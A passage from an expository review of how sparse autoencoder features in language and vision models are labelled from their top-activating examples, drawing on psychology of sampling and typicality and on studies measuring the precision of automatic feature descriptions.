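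The basic effect of the selection rule is robust. It appeared in all nine experiments by Hayes and colleagues, including five that they disclose but left out of the main paper. The other results are less secure. For example, in one of the omitted experiments, different people saw samples of different sizes, and sample size made no difference.

Later experiments replicated the effect and measured its size. In *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024), participants saw twelve small birds that had plaxium, then rated from 1 to 10 how likely various animals were to have it.

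| Participants in experiment | Mean rating if only small birds could enter | Mean rating if only animals with plaxium could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 281 | 5.15 | 4.38 |
| 200 | 5.32 | 4.66 |
| 560 | 5.39 | 4.65 |

The difference is consistent but less than one point on the scale. In the two later experiments, some participants learned after seeing the birds that the explanation was wrong and that the other robot had collected the birds. Their ratings moved to about the level of participants who had the correct explanation from the start. Earlier work by Ransom and colleagues found little effect when the explanation came after the sample. Hayes, Pham and colleagues think the task was easier with familiar animals than with the rocks used in that work.

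The averages also hide differences between people. Goswami and Hayes (2023), in *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning*, report that in earlier research only about half of the participants showed the effect individually. In their own experiment with 201 people, a worked example with coloured balls in a bag, followed by practice with feedback, increased the effect. In a second experiment, training helped only participants who had understood the selection rules poorly at the start.

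People may also assume that someone chose the examples for a purpose. They usually generalize a property more broadly when diverse examples share it than when similar ones do. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that this effect depends on believing that a helpful agent chose the examples. Someone who believes this about five nearly identical top examples might take their similarity as a sign that the feature is narrow, when it may only reflect how the ranking works.

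Participants in all these experiments were told the selection rule, and the property was either present or absent. Mutual fund advertising is closer to a top list, because companies choose which funds to advertise by their past performance. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile. Both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as representative unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. For a large, well-known company, a reminder of the wider set of funds also reduced the error. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection but tend not to think about the cases they haven't seen.

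The size of the pool is easy to overlook too. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six experiments in which 10,092 US adults predicted how much others would like an option they had chosen. A larger set of options makes a well-liked choice more likely. Participants consistently underestimated this effect, but less so when something drew their attention to the size of the set. By analogy, someone who reads five top examples may give little thought to whether they came from ten thousand excerpts or ten million.

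## Why the strongest example is often not a typical one

Readers of a feature's top examples may also take them for typical ones. In everyday speech, a "good example" can mean either an average case or an extreme one. Psychologists have studied both kinds in human categories, and their results help clarify which kind a top example is. Measurements of two well-known language-model features show how much the weaker inputs can differ from the strongest.

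### Typical members

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, argued that many categories have better and worse members, whereas on the traditional view every object with a category's defining attributes belongs to it equally. People agree, for example, that a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. The clearest cases are the category's prototypes. To explain where prototypes come from, they used Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members overlap like the strings AB, BC, CD and DE, with no element common to all.

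In one study, 400 students listed attributes for members of six everyday categories, with 20 members in each. Each attribute's score was the number of members that had it, and each member's total was the sum of its attributes' scores. Members with higher totals tended to be the ones that people in an earlier study had rated as more typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. A prototype in this sense is a central member, one that shares many attributes with the others.

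Rosch and Mervis found that hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category. Participants and audiences who were told this still felt sure that the members had many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis counted the attributes that the most typical members shared and those that the least typical members shared, and concluded that the illusion came from the examples that come to mind first.

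| Category | Shared by the five most typical | Shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |

The five most typical fruits were oranges, apples, bananas, peaches and pears, and the five least typical were pomegranates, dates, coconuts, tomatoes and olives. A definition of fruit based on what the first five share would be too narrow. So five examples from one end of a ranking can look much more uniform than the whole category, even when they are its most typical members.

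### Ideals and caricatures

In some categories, the best example is far from the average member. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, compared ordinary categories with ones that people form for a purpose, such as things not to eat on a diet. Similarity to the average member predicted typicality only in the ordinary categories. How often people met something as a member of the category predicted typicality in both kinds, and so did its closeness to an ideal. The ideal for the diet category is an extreme, a food with as many calories as possible.

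An extreme example can also become the best one because it is easy to tell apart from a neighbouring category. An early case is the peak-shift effect in animals. In 1959 Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light of 550 nanometres but not for responding to light of 560. The pigeons then responded most to shorter wavelengths, such as 540, which were further from the unrewarded wavelength than 550 was.

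Silliman and Kurtz (2021), in *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations*, looked for a similar shift in human judgments of typicality. Participants learned to sort squares into two overlapping groups that differed partly in their shade of grey. They then saw pairs of new squares from the same group and chose the more representative one. When one square's shade was more extreme than any in training and the other's was within the trained range, people preferred the extreme square by 54 to 11 in one group and 55 to 10 in the other.

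A second experiment varied size instead of shade and used much more extreme test squares. The training squares measured 3.5 to 6.6 centimetres, while the most extreme test squares measured 0.5 and 16. People still preferred the extremes, but by smaller margins of 48 to 26 and 54 to 20. The tiny square had no clear advantage over new squares that were less extreme. Silliman and Kurtz also excluded participants who hadn't learned the groups, so the results describe people who succeeded at a hard task. They call such exaggerated members caricatures and note that the effect depends on having a neighbouring category. Whether ideals shape typicality at all is still contested, and they cite a 2011 paper by Kim and Murphy as a dissenting view.

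### Which kind a top example is

A top example is extreme by construction, because the ranking selects for high activation. Whether it is also central depends on how the feature computes its activation. Let h be the network's list of activations on an input, and let μ be the average of h over all inputs that express some concept. A feature whose value falls with the distance between h and μ would reach its maximum at the prototype. An SAE of the kind described earlier instead computes

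f(x) = w · h(x) + c, with negative results replaced by zero

where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. For an active feature, moving h a further distance along w always raises f, so the function has no peak at μ. If the network rescales every h to the same length, f is highest for the input whose direction is closest to w, and this need not be the direction of μ either.

The strongest examples can be far from typical. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 sentences about citrus fruit, and its activations are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of the sentences then have activations between 3 and 7, while the top five average about 8.5. Any property that tends to rise with the activation will also be higher than usual in the top five. For example, if the number of fruit names in a sentence has a correlation of 0.5 with the activation, and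 the two are jointly normal, the top five will average 1.75 standard deviations more fruit names than usual. Properties unrelated to the activation will be at their usual levels.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that retrieving the images that most activate an image model's feature often yields only "a few extreme prototypes", which do not represent the natural images the feature responds to. (Psychologists would call these caricatures, not prototypes.) The problem is worse if researchers synthesize an image to maximize the activation, since the result can activate the feature very strongly and look like nothing in the natural world.

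### The Arabic-script feature across its range

The best-documented language feature from the early work on SAEs is the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model in 2023. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens that activate the feature above 5, 81% of all tokens that activate it, and 25% of those that activate it most weakly (see the first section).

These percentages imply that most of the exceptions have low activations. Arabic tokens make up 81% of the extension and non-Arabic tokens the other 19%. Because 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5 are Arabic, those tokens can make up at most 83% of the extension. Otherwise they would include more Arabic tokens than the whole extension does. The non-Arabic tokens above 5 are 2% of that group, which is less than two of the 19 percentage points. At least nine in ten non-Arabic tokens therefore have an activation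 of 5 or less, and a list of top examples would show almost none of them.

The feature's weakest activations still carry information about Arabic. Only 25% of the tokens that activate it this weakly are Arabic, but that is about 190 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the training tokens.

Some weak activations that seem to contradict a feature's label may be correct cases that a crude test misses. Bricken and colleagues tested whether a token was Arabic using a score based on its characters, which works well for a script that has its own. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, their score looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it missed real sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or gaps. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but the score often missed DNA at lower activations.

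### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and named one of the resulting features after the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations are also on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

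Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations of the feature and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each text fitted the feature's name. It rated all the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the name. The feature was one of four they chose because they were straightforward to interpret, so it should be an easier case than most.

Another of the four, from a smaller SAE, responds to popular tourist attractions in general. Its displayed top texts mention the Egyptian pyramids, the Alamo and the Louvre, but it is also active on the Golden Gate Bridge. Each of the two features is active on the kind of input that the other responds to most, yet someone who compared only their top texts would think the features had nothing in common.

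The feature's strongest examples are all about one bridge, and only the weaker activations show that it also responds to other landmarks. The strongest examples of the earlier feature are misleading in the same way, because it responds to all even numbers but most strongly to powers of two.

### The dispute over weak activations

The essay *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that "a feature isn't its highest activating examples". It points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits only at very high activations, which the essay estimates by eye from a published graph to be under 10% of the total. If that is right, the name has a recall below 10% at a threshold of zero. The essay compares this to naming water "the drowning liquid", which is misleading because it describes only an extreme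 case.

The essay also criticizes Anthropic's feature pages, which sample texts from evenly spaced bands of activation. Each band gets the same amount of space, even if the lowest one contains nearly all the active texts. The essay proposes labeling each band with its share of the activations. Sampling by deciles, each with a tenth of the active texts, would show the typical case more directly.

An activation can be meaningful even when its text is rated a poor fit for the bridge. A text about another suspension bridge can be irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge and still belong to a consistent pattern of landmarks. Low ratings are therefore strong evidence against the feature's name, but weaker evidence that the feature lacks a coherent meaning.

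One reply is that large activations matter more because they change the model's output more. Bricken and colleagues could make a strong case for this in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is linear in its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They also removed the Arabic feature and found that it had been helping the model predict Arabic text, both at the highest activations and at about half that level, with larger effects when it was more active. But this test did not cover the lowest activations, where most of the non-Arabic tokens are. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues say that the link between activation and effect rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments.

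Even if each weak activation has a small effect, there may be very many of them. A commenter on the essay therefore proposed weighting inputs by activation. If C is the set of inputs that the description covers, the weighted recall is

(sum of f(x) over active inputs in C) / (sum of f(x) over all active inputs)

Suppose 10% of a feature's active inputs fit its name and have an activation of 10, while the other 90% don't fit and have an activation of 1. Recall is 10% if every active input counts equally, but 53% if each is weighted by its activation. Bricken and colleagues plotted the Arabic feature's activations with this weighting and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. Weighting works well in that case because the feature is strongly active on a lot of Arabic.

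Inferring a feature's meaning from its strongest examples works less well when high activations are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 inputs and its activations follow an exponential distribution, with higher values increasingly rare. The maximum will be about ten times the average. Inputs above half the maximum will be less than 1% of the active inputs and contribute about 4% of the total activation. A description that fits only those inputs would have low recall, whether or not inputs are weighted by activation.

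The other reply is that weak activations may be noise, and some of them probably are. One comment under the essay suggested hiding everything below about half of a feature's maximum. In the Arabic case, Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point. Its closest matching feature had activations that correlated 0.91 with the first feature's, but it was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. If the stray activations were essential to how such a model represents Arabic, the two features should share them, so some probably come from the particular training run. However, the 190-fold excess of Arabic among the weakest activations and the landmarks around the Golden Gate Bridge are too systematic to be noise.

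The commenter who proposed the weighting also reported that removing small activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones does. The commenter gave no figures, so this is only weak evidence. The commenter added that if other parts of the network use the small activations, a researcher who understands only the large ones can't fully explain what those parts compute.

The dispute matters more for some uses of a feature than for others. The essay accepts that a researcher can steer a model by forcing a feature far above its usual range, because the feature's name is accurate in that range. But an alarm triggered by a "code error" feature would often be false, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors. Weighting by activation doesn't help, because the alarm counts every crossing of the threshold equally.

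### From tennis court to tennis ball

An image feature shows another way the strongest inputs can differ from the rest. Zhou and colleagues used a variant of an SAE to study DINOv3, a vision model. They steered a diffusion model towards images that activated a chosen feature. For one feature, the images with lower activations had green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent. At the highest activations, the ball was always present and the background varied more.

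Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably label the feature "tennis ball", which would be too narrow if courts without a ball also activate it. The weaker inputs of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included other landmarks, so the broader label "landmarks" covers many of them. A broader category of balls wouldn't cover tennis courts, so the label would have to name the setting, as "tennis" does.

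The example has limits, and Zhou and colleagues present it only as an illustration. It concerns a single feature, and the images are synthetic, so they don't show how often natural photographs of empty courts activate the feature. The steering may also distort the strongest images, because in a test on a different feature, the generated images moved steadily further from the generator's normal output as their activation increased. A court also makes a ball more likely, so a weak activation on an empty court could reflect partial evidence of a ball rather than a second thing the feature represents.

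### Where the comparison with human categories fails

The participants in the typicality studies knew which category they were judging. They could call an olive a poor example of fruit because they already knew roughly what "fruit" covers. A researcher who ranks inputs by activation has no known category to compare them with, because the researcher is still trying to find the category.

People can also separate how typical something is from whether it belongs to a category. A penguin is an unusual bird, but most people would say it is fully a bird. Psychologists disagree about how distinct the two judgments are, and Hampton (2007) argues in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* that prototype theory can explain both. A feature's activation is a single number that has to represent both typicality and membership. An activation of 0.5 could mean an unusual case of the concept, a doubtful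 case or a stray activation, and the threshold determines whether the input belongs to the extension.

The boundaries of features can be strange by human standards. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. When it does, their main Arabic feature is usually active only on the second token, and a different feature is active on the first. No reader of Arabic has a concept that covers only the second half of a letter. A feature can also have several unrelated meanings, whereas each member of a human category usually resembles some of the others.

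People come to prefer caricatures by learning to tell one category from another, and the ideals of purpose-built categories come from what people want to achieve. A feature's top examples are extreme because a ranking puts the largest values first, so they would be extreme even without a neighbouring category or a purpose.

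## How the language model that writes the description generalizes

Two readers can describe the same top examples differently because they have different expectations about which concepts are likely and where the examples came from. When a language model writes the description, these expectations come from its training and its prompt. In Bayesian terms, the model has a prior over descriptions. Among the descriptions that fit the examples, it may or may not favour the narrower ones.

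### What the prompt shows and asks for

In the full prompt that Paulo and colleagues published, each example is a short passage with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of those tokens and their activations. The unmarked tokens are inactive inputs, so the explainer can use them to work out which words in a passage matter. But the prompt includes no passage in which the feature is inactive throughout, and it doesn't specify whether the examples are the strongest ones or a random sample. The explainer would have to guess how the examples were selected, whereas the students in the plaxium experiment knew the selection rule and could allow for it.

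The prompt includes a worked example with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The answer given is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The labels "idioms" and "informal English" would also fit the three passages, so the example encourages the explainer to jump from a few phrases to a familiar category. In a longer version with reasoning steps, one step is the observation that activations are highest for the more common idioms. The answer then limits the feature to "common idioms", even though that observation implies only that less common idioms activate it less strongly.

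The numerical activations seem to matter little. When Paulo and colleagues left them out, the median score of the descriptions fell from 0.76 to 0.75 on one measure and from 0.74 to 0.73 on another, and stayed at 0.68 on a third. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't clearly help either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored about as well as those of Llama 3.1 70B, though Paulo and colleagues had not tuned the prompt for Claude.

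The demand for brevity probably matters more. The prompt requires the explainer to be "short and concise" and not to list possible interpretations. An explainer that finds two descriptions equally plausible therefore has to choose one, and the reader doesn't learn that there was a second. In the number game, a player can express this kind of uncertainty by giving a doubtful number a rating of one half.

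Neuronpedia's prompt *np_acts-logits-general* adds the feature's promoted output tokens to the top examples, like the Neuronpedia method described earlier. Its instructions are visible because the explainer's reasoning, which repeats them, was published on the site as a label, apparently by accident. They call for a specific label of 3 to 20 words that avoids listing tokens and phrases such as "words related to". Since May 2025, the instructions in Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a modified version of OpenAI's original prompt, have also called for more concision and discouraged such phrases.

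The stray reasoning is about a feature whose most active tokens include "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". At one point the explainer proposes the pattern of a specific word plus an expected next element, which would fit almost any text. None of the instructions it repeats lets it answer that there is no pattern.

Showing the explainer a feature's promoted tokens can lead it to label the feature's output instead of its inputs. Neuronpedia reports that an explainer given only activations described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, but answered "cities" once it also saw the promoted tokens. The second label is neater, but the feature is presumably active just before a city name, perhaps on "in" or "from", so a reader who takes "cities" as a description of its inputs will wrongly expect it to be active on "Paris".

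### Language models in the number game

The number game can test how an explainer generalizes separately from how it words its labels, because the player only answers yes or no. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the game to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They used 255 sets of one to four example numbers from a 2016 study by Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi. For each set, people had judged whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with the examples. o1-mini answered the same questions ten times.

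Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with Tenenbaum's Bayesian model and with versions that lacked one of its parts. They measured the difference as a divergence, which ranges from 0, when two patterns of answers are identical, to a maximum of 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
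| Full model, settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version fits o1-mini best and people worst. A hypothesis consistent with the examples has a likelihood of 1/|h|ⁿ, so the smallest consistent hypothesis has the highest likelihood, which means this version follows the subset principle.

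People and o1-mini differ most clearly after one example. Given only 15, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted little besides 15 itself. The Bayesian model's hypotheses include single numbers, and {15} makes the example 20 times as probable as "multiples of 5" does. Without a prior that penalizes such a small set, the model favors {15}. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the standard model as people's were. Explainers usually see more than four examples, so such narrow generalization may seldom affect them, except perhaps when the top examples are near-copies of a single passage. Even the best version of the Bayesian model fits o1-mini only loosely, with a divergence of 0.42.

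People may still take size into account, even though removing the size principle slightly improved the fit to the human data, from 0.36 to 0.33. Those figures average over sets of one to four examples, and the principle has the least effect when there are few. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, used the same human data but kept only the 146 sets that fit at least two mathematical rules. In these sets, people's majority answers matched the smallest rule more often as the number of examples grew, though less reliably than the Bayesian model's answers did. People probably narrow their guesses, but less sharply than 1/|h|ⁿ implies, which would agree with the mixture of strong and weak sampling that Navarro, Dry and Lee proposed.

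Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested five language models, which tended to err in the opposite direction from o1-mini. Asked directly, Llama 3 8B said yes to 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. In most of the models, more examples did not bring the answers closer to the smallest rule. GPT-4o could identify even numbers, squares and multiples of 6 almost perfectly, but made little use of this until the prompt listed the properties of each number. It then answered much as people do. Results were similar in a game with 500 cities, where the rules were categories such as "European cities". So a model can know enough to prefer a small hypothesis and still not prefer it unless the prompt lists the candidates, which the explainer prompts described above don't do.

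### Tests on newer models

All these models are now old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models, the latest from April 2026. In one item from the number game, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

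The newer models chose the larger set, contrary to the subset principle, presumably because "odd numbers" is such an obvious rule. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers and excludes 41, while there are 50 odd numbers up to 100, so the three examples favour the range by 2³, or 8 to 1. Wu and colleagues picked this item because the models disagreed so strongly with people, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

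Newer models can also start with too narrow a hypothesis. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) gave 12 models three items from a hidden category, which the models had to identify by proposing further items and learning whether they fitted. In one case the hidden category was "animal", but the three items, a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, came from the subcategory "vertebrate". Almost all the models had a hypothesis narrower than the hidden category in more than half of their turns, as judged by GPT-5 Mini.

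Guessing "vertebrate" instead of "animal" from three vertebrates is a reasonable mistake, because three random animals would probably include an insect or a worm if the sampling reflected the number of species. A feature's top examples can mislead an explainer in the same way if they all come from one part of the feature's range. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the hidden category in 75% of games, but it could test its guesses, while an explainer that writes its description in one step cannot. In 92% of the games it lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about spelling or another surface property of the words. A prompt that marks individual tokens might encourage the same kind of guess.

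### Why labels can still be too broad

Since Leo Gao first observed the problem in 2023, researchers have mostly complained that descriptions are too broad, whereas they should mostly be too narrow if explainers pick the smallest hypothesis that fits. Paulo and colleagues did find narrower descriptions when the explainer saw only top examples.

Part of the answer may be that an explainer chooses among phrases, not among all possible sets of inputs. Suppose a feature is active on citrus fruit only when the fruit directly follows a number, as in "two lemons", which happens in 8 of the 40 citrus sentences. No common word covers exactly those eight. If "citrus fruit" is the narrowest short label that fits, an explainer that follows the subset principle perfectly will choose it, and its precision will be 20%.

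Removing a restriction ("after a number") from a description makes it broader, but removing an alternative ("and other landmarks") makes it narrower. Brevity should therefore broaden descriptions mainly for features that are more specific than the concepts people have names for.

The word limit isn't the only cause either. Neuronpedia's page for np_acts-logits-general shows 19 recent labels besides the stray reasoning, all by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. None is longer than five words, although the instructions allow 20, and nine are shorter than the three-word minimum. Some look very broad, such as "addresses specific topics". Another is a list, "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", which would be too narrow if the feature is also active on "Shakespeare".

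A preference for familiar concepts is another likely cause, and people share it. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then fine-tuned it on the human answers from 2016. On sets it had not seen, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model. The fine-tuning greatly increased the influence of "even", "odd" and "ends in the same digit". For the examples 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model favours "multiples of 6", which people largely missed. The examples support that rule over "even numbers" by about 10 to 1, so people's preference for familiar rules must have been strong enough to outweigh them.

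An explainer on Neuronpedia wrote out its reasoning for a similar choice. The top texts mentioned Welsh, Gaelic, Breton and Irish, and the explainer described "Welsh and Gaelic" as "a bit too narrow" and "Celtic languages" as good. The broader label may well be right, since the texts cover several Celtic languages. But the explainer might choose the same label even if the feature did not respond to Breton.

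Familiarity has somewhat better support than brevity as a cause, because the models that accepted 41 had no label to shorten. But the evidence is thin, resting on a single extreme item and an analogy with people. A more direct test of brevity would give an explainer the same examples and vary only the permitted length.

### One label for many features

Short, familiar labels also tend to repeat. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The features came from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels averaged three words, and only 235 were distinct. The experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns", and 82% of all the features shared their label with at least one other.

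McCann expresses the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits (log₂ 722), and a label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

A label shared by several features isn't necessarily too broad. The 101 features come from many layers, and several layers may each have a feature that responds to all plural nouns and nothing else. But if two features respond to different sets of words, one label can't match both exactly. The annotators' notes suggest that this happened, because the annotators restricted some "plural nouns" features to algebra or to scientific texts. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a note with a hedge such as "mostly" or "except", which the short label leaves out.

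How often labels are reused depends partly on which features the annotators looked at. Nearly all of the 15 most common labels concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the collection covers a small area of language in unusual detail. A random sample of features would probably have more varied labels.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests whether a label separates a feature f from its neighbours. The neighbours are the k other features whose active inputs overlap most with those of f. For each neighbour g, one samples pairs of texts, with t⁺ activating f but not g, and t⁻ activating g but not f. A language model acting as judge reads the label and estimates the probability J that a feature with this label is active on each text. The score is

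average over the k neighbours of P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

Suppose f responds to citrus fruit and its neighbour responds to berries. The label "fruit" fits a sentence about oranges and one about strawberries equally well, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. The label "citrus fruit" should score close to 1. The neighbour's texts are near misses, which a random sample of inactive text would rarely contain. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this method takes about 32 times as much compute as a standard score.

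An alternative in the same paper takes less compute and divides a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. This penalty seems too large, since it would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even for a feature that the label describes perfectly.

McCann has not yet computed the discrimination score for any feature, and the study includes no labels written by a language model. McCann expects such labels to repeat across features even more often than the human annotators' labels, because explainer models see fewer activations than the annotators did and write equally brief labels. That is plausible for a label like "addresses specific topics", but the list from "Shakiness" to "Shakira" is unlikely to appear on a second feature.

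## Evidence that descriptions are too broad

A researcher can check whether a description is too broad by writing new texts that fit it and running them through the model. The share of these texts that activate the feature is an estimate of the description's precision. Researchers have run such tests since 2023, first on neurons and later on SAE features.

### Neuron descriptions put to the test

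*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audits the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation, so they were testing some of the best. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the description covers and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered it.

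Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. More than a third of the words that a description covered therefore left its neuron inactive, as in these cases:

| Description | Active on | Inactive on |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns for people or entities | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking |
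| Technology words, specifically Linux and robots | Raspberry Pi | Ubuntu |
| "Most" and words related to comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |

A high score from OpenAI doesn't rule out such errors. OpenAI computed it from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the error only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%. A list of the words covered by the description would always include "2001". But such a list gives rare words as much weight as common ones, so a neuron that misses only rare words would do worse on it than on ordinary text.

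Precision also depends on how the description is read. One of GPT-4's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. Over 30% of the labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, leave less room for interpretation and had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

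A description can have low precision because it is too general, when a more specific one would fit. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them. Adding "after the word 'on'" would have made the label more precise. (The label was also too narrow, since the neuron was active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on".) Precision can also be low because the feature has gaps, meaning it is inactive on scattered inputs that have nothing obvious in common. This case is harder because no short description can exclude exactly those inputs.

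### New texts without a description

Tian and colleagues tried to measure the gaps separately by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, with the same mix of strongest and weaker examples as in SAEBench. The model then wrote ten similar texts, such as new sentences about watermelons if the excerpts mentioned them. The feature's hit rate is the share of these new texts that activate it.

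They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept a feature only if it had at least 15 active excerpts in 2 million tokens and was still active on at least 90% of those excerpts after they were shortened. This left 2,061 features, of which 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of 0.9 or more. Most of these 1,347 had high hit rates, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 (1.7%) that were active on a fifth or fewer.

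With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 features may be included by chance. A feature with a true hit rate of 70% would be active on five or fewer of its ten texts about 15% of the time. It would be active on two or fewer only about once in 600 cases, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23.

Badly written texts could also explain the failures. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with examples of a feature's active text, without knowing each text's source. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. Of the 24 texts that did activate it, they rated 83% indistinguishable. The samples are too small to show whether this difference is real, but the failures clearly weren't off-topic. Copying isn't a problem either, since a new text was slightly less likely to share five or more consecutive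 tokens with an example than two examples were to share with each other.

Wider SAEs had lower hit rates, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to avoid the problems of larger dictionaries. The averages exclude features that the filters removed, which made up 51% of features in the narrower SAEs and 79% in the widest. These were mainly rare features and ones that may need a longer context, and their hit rates are unknown.

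The method doesn't completely separate the two causes. GPT-4.1-mini and the annotators had to generalize from examples, much as an explainer does, so they could overlook a restriction, as with the feature that is active on citrus fruit only after a number. New sentences about lemons would then often fail to activate the feature, even though the annotators couldn't tell them apart from the examples. A low hit rate shows that a reasonable reading of the examples is too broad, but not whether the feature has a real gap or a pattern that everyone overlooked.

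### Descriptions that lose information

Tian and colleagues also mention a preliminary experiment in which they gave the model an automatic description along with the examples. The texts it wrote then activated the feature less often. They give no figures, but after inspecting some of the texts, they attributed the drop to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise. If they are right, adding an automatic description can make things worse for a reader who already has the examples.

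He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured how often texts written from a feature's description triggered that feature. They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used descriptions by three explainers from Neuronpedia and by their own explainer, SAEExplainer.

| Explainer | Lowest rate in any layer | Highest rate in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 16% | 38% |
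| GPT-5 | 19% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% |
| SAEExplainer | 27% | 58% |

These rates are far below the averages of 85% to 94% that Tian and colleagues obtained without descriptions. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Tian and colleagues used a smaller model and excluded many of the harder features. But the difference is so large that faulty descriptions probably account for a good part of it.

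He et al. trained SAEExplainer to describe a feature from its direction, without example texts. It first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then generated several candidate descriptions for each feature, another model wrote texts from each candidate, and training favoured candidates whose texts activated the feature more strongly.

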